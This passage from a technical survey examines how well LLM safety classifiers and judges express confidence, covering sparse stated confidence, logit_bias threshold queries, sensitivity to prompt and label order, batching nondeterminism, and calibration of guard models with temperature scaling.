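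Models asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use just a few of the 101 possible values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general-knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of its answers to those questions were correct.

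Stated confidence still ranked answers fairly well in this experiment, with an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So Cook and Song's lower figures may not apply to large commercial models, although question answering differs from classification.

Dai and Wang also found that a 0–20 scale did better than 0–5 and 0–100 for every model, on a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers relative to task difficulty. The gain over 0–100 was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that the confidence loses no information. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread out the confidence ratings, which stayed near the top.

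*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how having few distinct confidence values limits the choice of threshold. On 872 film reviews, Qwen 3 32B used eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its classifications left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy would therefore have to reject another 16% of the reviews to make up a tenth of a percentage point.

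Published comparisons can hide how few thresholds a method has. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of rejected items and measure the area under the curve. If a method has only a few points on the curve, joining them with straight lines counts thresholds the method doesn't have. Among five methods, agreement among four samples ranked first when the points were joined with straight lines (area 0.808) and last when they were joined with steps (0.683). The area for token scores was 0.723 either way.

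If token probabilities are available, they can also fill the gaps between stated values. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit of the percentage with its expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), over d from 0 to 9

Suppose the model writes "95" as its confidence, with probability 0.8 on 9 and 0.2 on 8 for the first digit, and 0.9 on 5 and 0.1 on 0 for the second. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a confidence of 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. On the film reviews, the method raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews.

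### Why studies disagree

In the same experiments, stated confidence ranked Qwen 3 32B's verdicts better than token scores did, with an average AUROC of 0.661 against 0.623 over four datasets. Cook and Song found the opposite for the same model, with 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.772 for token scores. The two studies share only one dataset, SST-5, and use different prompts.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the prompt can affect token scores. They tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed while measuring the answer's token score after different prompts. The token scores had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The change of prompt clearly reversed which method had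 the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Most of the change came from instructions such as a request for only a short answer. A moderation prompt that lists its labels already contains such an instruction, so the effect may well be smaller there. Merdjanovska and colleagues read their token scores from the same prompt that produced the label, so the effect doesn't explain their result. The safest approach is to take the score from the exact prompt that produces the verdict and compare the methods on labelled examples from the task.

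### Asking whether a hidden score exceeds a threshold

Some APIs that hide token probabilities still let the user add a constant to a token's logit through the logit_bias setting. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use this setting to test whether a hidden score reaches a chosen threshold t. They add −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of "unsafe" and decode greedily, so the model writes "unsafe" exactly when the token score is at least t. Adding a large extra constant to both labels prevents any other token from being chosen, but it also hides refusals, as masking the other tokens does.

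In the previous section's example, the logits were 4.1 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe", which gives a score of 0.82. For t = 0.8, the software adds −1.39 to the "unsafe" logit, and "unsafe" still leads by 0.11. For t = 0.9, it adds −2.20, and "safe" leads by 0.70. These two calls show that the score is between 0.8 and 0.9, and further calls would narrow the range.

Evaluating the classifier takes only one call per labelled item. To estimate the Brier score, the software draws a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each item. It records 2(1 − t) if the item is harmful and its score is below t, 2t if the item is benign and its score is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The expected average of these numbers is the Brier score. For example, a harmful item with a score of 0.7 should contribute (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The random threshold exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.3, and the recorded number then averages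 0.3, so the expected contribution is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

To estimate calibration error, the software splits the items into groups, gives each group its own threshold, and compares neighbouring groups to find the error in each band of scores. Plaud and colleagues tested this on four open models and two question sets, simulating an API that hides the scores. With one call per item, it estimated calibration error more accurately than stated confidence or a single sample in six of the eight combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on true-or-false questions made from MMLU, the ECE from the full scores was 0.060. Estimates were typically off by 0.012 with threshold queries, 0.014 with eight samples per item, and 0.404 with stated confidence.

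The same answers can be used to fit temperature scaling. With 1,024 questions for fitting, this recovered, on average, over 98% of the improvement that full access to the scores would have given.

The method needs labelled data, two single-token labels and an API that offers logit_bias. Estimates of calibration error improve more slowly with extra data than they would with full scores. A live filter could use logit_bias to apply any threshold with one call per message, although Plaud and colleagues didn't test a moderation system.

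### What is possible without token access

If the API offers neither token probabilities nor logit_bias, the choice is between stated confidence and repeated sampling. Merdjanovska and colleagues counted input and output tokens for Qwen 3 32B and compared the total with the number of tokens needed to ask for the label alone.

| Method | Cost | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 4.0× | 0.573 | 0.296 |
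| One stated confidence | 1.7× | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 2.3× | 0.689 | 0.202 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 6.8× | 0.678 | 0.238 |

Asking for two guesses seems to give the best results for the compute it uses. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had the highest AUROC (0.710) and the lowest ECE (0.131). Averaging four stated confidences takes more compute but produces more distinct values, which allows more possible thresholds.

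Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one label and can give an "unsafe" score only in steps of 0.1. If the model's probability of "unsafe" is 0.5, the standard error of the ten-sample estimate is 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 samples. Sampling is especially unreliable at low thresholds. At a sampling temperature of 1, a filter that flags any message with at least one "unsafe" output in ten would miss 35% of messages with a 10% probability of "unsafe" and flag about 10% of messages with a 1% probability.

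A user in this position can send the least confident verdicts to a reviewer and use labelled examples to check how often verdicts at each stated confidence level are correct. A threshold that needs finer distinctions, such as one for a very low false positive rate, usually requires a model that exposes its token probabilities.

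## Sensitivity to prompt wording, label order and repeated runs

Changing the prompt changes a model's scores for the same items, and even an identical prompt can give slightly different scores on a second run. Researchers usually measure this with the flip rate, the share of items whose label changes.

### How a prompt shifts the threshold

Let d(x) be the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit for message x. A simple model splits it into two parts:

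d(x) = s(x) + b

Here s(x) is the evidence in the message, and b is a bias that the prompt adds to every message's score, for example because its wording sounds strict or the model tends to choose the label listed first. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a message when s(x) exceeds −b. A bias of −1 therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold on an unbiased score from 0.5 to 0.73. Plaud and colleagues use this equivalence deliberately by adding a constant to one label's logit.

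A constant bias doesn't change the ranking of the messages, so AUROC stays the same. It flips only borderline verdicts, all in the same direction. A new prompt can also change how the model interprets individual messages. This changes s(x), and no single constant can correct it.

### Wording of the policy

Rewording a policy changes the tokens before the message but not the message or the permitted labels. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six chat models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and prompts that differed only in surface wording gave rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart. For GPT-4.1's responses, the rate varied by only 2.1 points across all twelve prompts.

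Much of this looks like a change in b. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of four prompt designs, and the third was nearly always the strictest. In two of the designs, the third wording described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first used "senior AI safety evaluator". The harmful rate varied across wordings by 39.6 points on copyright requests, where harm is often debatable, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

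Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compared the effects of rewording a policy and changing its meaning on LLM judges that labelled records of AI agents' actions safe or unsafe. Three annotators certified that the reworded policies meant the same as the originals. For four small commercial models, rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that flipped when the original prompt was rerun. Moving exceptions into a section at the front of the policy was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the policy's content clearly affected the verdicts.

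A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips under the equivalent rewrites. Ambiguous cases made up half of the sample from the main benchmark but only about 10% of the full dataset, so flips would probably be rarer on a representative sample.

Paraphrasing the message being classified can also change its label. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrases changed Llama Guard 3 8B's label for 0.25% of items it had labelled safe with high confidence and 83% of items with ambiguous scores.

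### Formatting

A prompt's formatting includes its spaces, punctuation and line breaks, but not its words. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing the formatting alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 33.7% to 52.0%, and GPT-4o's from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. On Banking77, with the intent names replaced by codes such as "class_00", Llama's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

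These are extreme results from a fragile setup. Even with the best separator, Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on MMLU than the 63.9% it reached in *Mind the Gap*. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the choice of separator changed its accuracy by only 5.8 points. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen 2.5 7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. A line break, which most developers would use anyway, was among the best separators.

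### Examples and their order

Reordering the labelled examples in a prompt changes which labels appear closest to the text being classified. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 200 film reviews, using five sentiment labels and 25 examples. They reversed the numbering of the labels, rearranged the examples, and moved some or all of the examples after the review. The table shows flip rates for five of the models. All columns except the last use greedy decoding.

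| Model | Label numbering reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt twice, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the label-reversal column compares two prompts, while the next two count a flip if any of several arrangements changes the verdict. Some flips do little harm, such as a change from "positive" to "very positive". But Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.5% flip rate reflects a real problem, because putting all the examples after the review cut its accuracy by 26 points.

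In further tests on Qwen 3 8B, going from five classes to two lowered every flip rate by 17 to 49 points. A safe/unsafe classifier should therefore be considerably more stable than these figures suggest. Using one example per class instead of five also reduced flips from reordering and moving examples, and raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

### Label names and label order

Changing a label's name changes which token's logit the software reads. Changing label order can mean listing the same names in a different sequence or giving each number or letter a different meaning. Wang and colleagues changed the meanings. In one prompt 1 meant "very negative", and in the other it meant "very positive", so a model that answers "5" to both gives opposite ratings.

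On Qwen 3 8B, replacing numbers with natural-language labels raised accuracy by only 1.3 points but raised the label-order flip rate by 59.5 points. Listing the five words in a different order is unlikely to cause that many flips. The reversed prompt may have remapped the words as it did the numbers, so that "very negative" stood for very positive reviews. A model that used the words in their ordinary sense would then have flipped on most items. The result is therefore weak evidence against using "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, but it does show that accuracy under one prompt is a poor guide to stability. Removing the explanation of the numbers also raised the label-order flip rate, by 48.8 points, while lowering accuracy by 3.7 points.

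Swapping the labels can also change which kind of error is more common, as it did in 4 of 12 cells in the Safety-Flag study, covered in the next section.

Using letters as labels avoids the influence of a label word's meaning, but a model may prefer "A" whatever it stands for. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave twelve open models 3,679 multiple-choice questions with the options in six orders. The models averaged 75% with the original order, but on average they answered only 60% of the questions correctly in all six. Shuffling the options changes both their letters and their positions, so this result doesn't show whether the models favored certain letters or certain positions. Separating the two effects would require swapping the letters while keeping the options in place.

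### Correcting label bias

Three common corrections try to remove b without labelled data. Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). Like Holtzman and colleagues' correction, it divides each label's probability by its probability after a neutral text, in this case the same prompt with an empty or meaningless message such as "N/A". With two labels, taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

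d(x) − d(empty) = [s(x) + b] − [s(empty) + b] = s(x) − s(empty)

The bias cancels, and what remains is correct if the empty message gives no evidence for either label.

Batch calibration, from Zhou and colleagues (2023), uses real messages instead. It divides each label's probability by that label's average probability over a batch. If m is the average "unsafe" score in the batch, the corrected logit difference is

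d(x) − ln(m / (1 − m))

This is positive exactly when the message's score is above m, so batch calibration with a threshold of 0.5 flags the messages that score above the batch average.

Label-swap averaging uses two prompts, one with A for safe and B for unsafe, and one with the letters swapped. If s(x) is the unsafe-minus-safe logit difference for input x without letter bias, and b is the model's bias toward B over A, the two prompts give differences of s(x) + b and s(x) − b, which average to s(x).

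Suppose a model has a 1.5-logit bias toward A, so b is −1.5 in the first prompt. Messages 1 and 2 are harmful, and messages 3 and 4 are benign. The classifier flags a message when the number is positive.

| Logit difference | 1 (harmful) | 2 (harmful) | 3 (benign) | 4 (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone, s(x) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| A = safe, B = unsafe | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Letters swapped | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
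| Contextual, empty message neutral | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Contextual, empty message reads as safe | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Batch calibration over these four | 2.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 | −3.75 |
| Average of the two letter orders | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The classifier misses message 2 with the first prompt and wrongly flags message 3 with the swapped prompt. Contextual calibration corrects the first prompt's error if the empty message is neutral, but a model may well lean towards "safe" on an empty message. In the fifth row, s(empty) is −2, so every corrected value is 2 too high and the classifier flags message 3.

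For batch calibration, the four scores of 0.82, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.01 average 0.32. The correction adds 0.75 to each logit difference, half of the actual bias, which is enough to get all four verdicts right. It fails when the batch has a very different class mix. In a batch of only messages 3 and 4, the average is 0.043. Message 3 scores 0.076, so its corrected logit difference is +0.59 and the classifier wrongly flags it. Unless all the scores are equal, batch calibration flags at least one message in every batch, even if all of them are harmless. It is therefore poorly suited to moderation traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, unless the operator estimates the bias on a balanced set and keeps that estimate fixed.

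Label-swap averaging requires no assumption about class mix, but it needs two calls per message and removes only the bias that reverses with the letters. If the policy's wording makes the model too strict under both orders, the average is too strict as well. Averaging also does not fully cancel the letter preference if that preference is stronger in one prompt than in the other. With more than two labels, the software has to rotate each label through every letter, which takes one call per label for each message.

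Wang and colleagues tested contextual calibration and label averaging on Qwen 3 8B over five datasets. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised label-order flips by 3.3 points. Label averaging lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. They report no flip rate for it because its output already combines both orders. A third method, PriDe, which estimates and removes the model's preference for each label symbol, left the flip rate almost unchanged. The bias in these tasks probably varied from item to item, in which case subtracting a constant can't remove it.

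When there are two labels, contextual and batch calibration do nothing more than move the threshold. A team with labelled examples can use them to choose the threshold directly, without guessing what an empty message or an average batch should score. The next section covers tests of contextual calibration on guard models.

### Several items in one prompt

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the policy appears only once, but an item's neighbours and its position in the long text can then affect the result. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models sets of 2,000 short items, 1,100 from one class and 900 from the other, and asked them to name the more common class. Each item was easy to classify on its own, and the correct answer did not depend on the order.

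Accuracy differed between the best and worst orders by at least 40 points for every model and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the items from the larger class came first. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers and found that 72% of the traces mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling three of the models to process every item did not reliably help. The order effect was still visible with 100 items.

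A moderation system would normally ask for one label per message, which makes it harder for the model to skip messages. Chen and colleagues didn't test that format. The model would still have the other messages and its own earlier labels in its context when it labels each message, so a run of harmful messages might affect the label of the next one. A developer can check for this by shuffling the messages and comparing the labels, or avoid it by sending one message per call.

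### Differences between identical runs

Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt sometimes gives different outputs, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of additions can therefore change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since each addition rounds back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The logits can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

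Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes the output of Qwen 2.5 0.5B by running the same texts alone and in batches of 32. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the most probable token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions, or about 1%. In 32-bit arithmetic it never changed. Repeating the texts alone produced no changes, so batching was the cause. In a test with another 16-bit format, all 62 changes occurred at positions where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05.

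In bfloat16, 99.9% of the changes to the gap between the top two logits were no larger than 0.375. With a threshold of 0.5, changes of up to that size would make a classifier's verdicts unstable only for scores between about 0.41 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.9, the range would be about 0.86 to 0.93. The changes may differ in size in a larger model.

Short labels are much more stable than long answers, where one changed token can alter everything after it. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response under five random seeds at temperature 0 for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B for 73.4%. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), batching changed only 0.51% of labels for safety behaviour and 0.14% for ordinary capability. These figures may be too high, because a manual review confirmed only 17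 of 63 apparent flips. Most of the others were rephrased refusals that the automatic scoring had misread.

Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of this variation but roughly doubles memory and computation. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tried recomputing only the final layer in 32 bits, and only when the top two logits were close. On one type of GPU, this raised exact agreement between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 points and added about 4% to the delay, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. A developer should also test with prompts of realistic length. Batching changed the logit gap at more than half the positions in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's model at 256 tokens, but had no effect at 512.

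Users of a commercial API can't control batching, but they can repeat the call. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two good answers was better. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on each question disagreed with the majority. A vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. These figures overstate run-to-run noise, because the order of the two answers also varied between runs. Voting doesn't remove a bias in the prompt, since the same bias affects every run.

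### False findings in research

Social scientists now use language models to label thousands of texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. If the model's error rates differ between the groups being compared, the labels can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 20% of the texts in each of two groups of 2,000 contain a certain political argument, and a classifier finds 90% of them. Its false positive rate is 5% in one group and 9% in the other, perhaps because of a difference in vocabulary. It then labels 22.0% of the first group and 25.2% of the second as positive, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02). Labelling more texts with the same classifier would make this false difference more statistically significant.

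In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks with five to seven prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

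In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. At least one combination hid a real effect in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. These figures describe what a dishonest researcher could achieve by choosing from 90 or more combinations, including some with very weak models. With only the seven best models, the false-positive figure was still 69.7%.

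The risk of false conclusions is smaller for honest researchers but still serious. GPT-4o's labels produced a false significant effect in 26.3% of null cases on average, compared with the intended 5%. The overall error rate, which also counts missed and reversed effects, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Some of these errors are slight, such as a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04. Error rates peaked near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial well away from it.

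Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This is consistent with the large effects of wording described above, because the analysis already controlled for labelling accuracy, and a better prompt would help mainly by improving that accuracy.

Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts, decoding settings and hypotheses before the analysis and registering them publicly. Researchers should then report every combination they tried, along with the spread of results, and release the labels and code. Reviewers should be suspicious of a study that reports a single combination without justifying it.

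A random sample of texts labelled by people gave the strongest protection against false positives. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections can bring the mixed approach's rate close to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error rate of about 20%, lower on average than any method that included model labels.

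When that much human labelling isn't feasible, Baumann and colleagues advise using the most capable models available, with detailed prompts and examples, and choosing among them by their performance on a human-labelled sample. They found no significant correlation between agreement among human annotators and the risk of a wrong conclusion, so they also warn against assuming that a task is safe to automate because annotators agree on it.

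## Measuring and correcting calibration

A human-labelled sample shows how often a classifier's verdicts at each level of confidence are right, so it can be used to measure calibration as well as error rates. Most of the generative classifiers tested so far are overconfident. Dividing their logits by a single fitted number removes much of the calibration error on data similar to that used for fitting, but often little on other data.

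### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To build one, an evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, then computes each bin's average confidence and the share of its verdicts that are right. The table shows these figures for 1,000 invented verdicts from a safe/unsafe classifier, whose confidence in its chosen label can't fall below 0.5.

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
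|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 750 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Each row becomes a bar whose height is the share of its verdicts that are correct, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. All five bars end below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident. Weighting the gap between each bar and the diagonal by the bin's share of all verdicts, then adding the results, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10.

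The diagram doesn't show that three quarters of the verdicts are in the last bin, so papers often print a histogram of confidence next to it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used both plots to compare a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much further above its accuracy.

### How ECE depends on the test

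Wide confidence bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.91 and are all right, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.99 but only 90 are right. If all 200 share a bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap between them is zero, but in separate bins each group has a gap of 0.09. Most verdicts from an overconfident classifier fall in the top equal-width bin, so a careful evaluator also tries bins with equal numbers of verdicts.

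**Sample size.** Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every verdict a confidence of 0.8. In a sample of 10 verdicts, the proportion that are correct will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, by chance. With 100 verdicts the average difference is about 0.03, and with 1,000 it is about 0.01. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance differences add up across bins and make classifiers look less well calibrated on small samples.

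Some safety test sets contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that labels every prompt unsafe with full confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on such a set, even though it would be useless in practice.

Class-conditional ECE, which is computed separately for harmful and benign items, exposes this problem. However, even a perfectly calibrated classifier doesn't score zero on it. If 100 items have an "unsafe" score of 0.8, good calibration means that 80 are harmful and 20 are benign. The classifier flags all 100, so its accuracy is 1 on the harmful items and 0 on the benign ones, which gives gaps of 0.2 and 0.8. Class-conditional ECE is therefore better for finding which class has the confident mistakes than for judging calibration.

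### Overconfidence in guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Seven contain user prompts, four contain chatbot responses, and one contains jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with the responses to them. The table gives ECE, and the values in the first two columns are averages over datasets. The last three guards judge only responses.

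| Guard model | Prompts | Responses | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 | 0.349 | 0.131 |
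| HarmBench Llama | – | 0.280 | – | 0.271 |
| HarmBench Mistral | – | 0.178 | – | 0.198 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 | – | 0.129 |

Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 0.9. The Llama Guard models mainly erred by classifying harmful content as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% of benign prompts and missed 50% of harmful ones.

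Calibration was about the same on responses to jailbreaks as on other responses, but much worse on jailbreak prompts than on ordinary prompts. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain this, because the original Llama Guard's ECE was between 0.66 and 0.77 for short, medium and long attacks.

WildGuard's ECE of 0.349 on the jailbreak prompts is puzzling because its F1 was 92.8%, so at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so it can explain at most about 0.13 of the 0.349. If the ECE and F1 figures are both right, WildGuard must have been underconfident about many of the attacks it caught.

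ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response, from 0.092 (Qwen) to 0.373 (Koala) for WildGuard and from 0.105 to 0.494 for Llama Guard. There were only 33 to 69 responses from each chatbot, and Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so chance probably accounts for a fair part of the spread.

Another test replaced the chatbot's response with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the user's prompt was safe and 16% when the prompt was unsafe. It was partly classifying the prompt when it should have been classifying the response, and temperature scaling can't correct that.

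### How training changes calibration

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chat model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that a 52-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Versions trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback were badly miscalibrated. Dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

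*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table gives ECE on MMLU, calculated over all four answer options, so the figures aren't comparable with those for guard models.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After, without template | After, with template |
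|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average and the template added 0.03, but accuracy improved at both steps. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than in the user's. With P(True), moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.10 on average, so a system that asks a model to check its own verdict may do better if it presents the verdict as the user's.

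Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three pairs of tuned and untuned models on three question sets. Tuning raised the ECE of token probabilities in all nine combinations, most sharply for Mistral 7B on MMLU, from 0.012 to 0.223. It lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of the nine. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse, but they asked the models to rate every option, including the three wrong ones, which penalises a model that rates everything highly. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*

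 (2026) found that tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, even languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

Training a model on the classification task itself can improve its calibration. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen 3 models on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Supervised training on the correct label cut the 8-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.039 and raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 88.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching the right verdict after writing out its reasoning, gave an accuracy of 88.8% but an ECE of 0.107. On XSTest, a dataset not used in training, ECE was 0.155 before training, 0.068 after supervised training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The supervised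 loss penalises confident errors more heavily, whereas the reward for a right verdict does not depend on confidence.

Developers can also discourage overconfidence during instruction tuning by using label smoothing, which trains the model towards a target probability slightly below 1 for the correct token and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but the benefit was smaller for Llama 3 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

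### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scores after training by dividing every logit by a fitted positive number T. If d is again the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, the score becomes

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

If d is 4, the uncorrected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98. With T = 4, the score becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A T below 1 makes the scores more extreme.

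To fit T, the software takes labelled items and chooses the value that gives the correct labels the highest total log-probability. Let mᵢ be the size of the logit gap for item i, ignoring its sign, and let rᵢ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence in the verdict is cᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−mᵢ / T)), and the sum to maximise is

Σ [ rᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to 1/T to zero gives

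Σ mᵢ rᵢ = Σ mᵢ cᵢ

The best temperature T makes average confidence equal average accuracy when both averages give more weight to items with larger logit gaps. If every item has a gap of 4 and 73% of the verdicts are right, confidence must be 0.73, so T is about 4.

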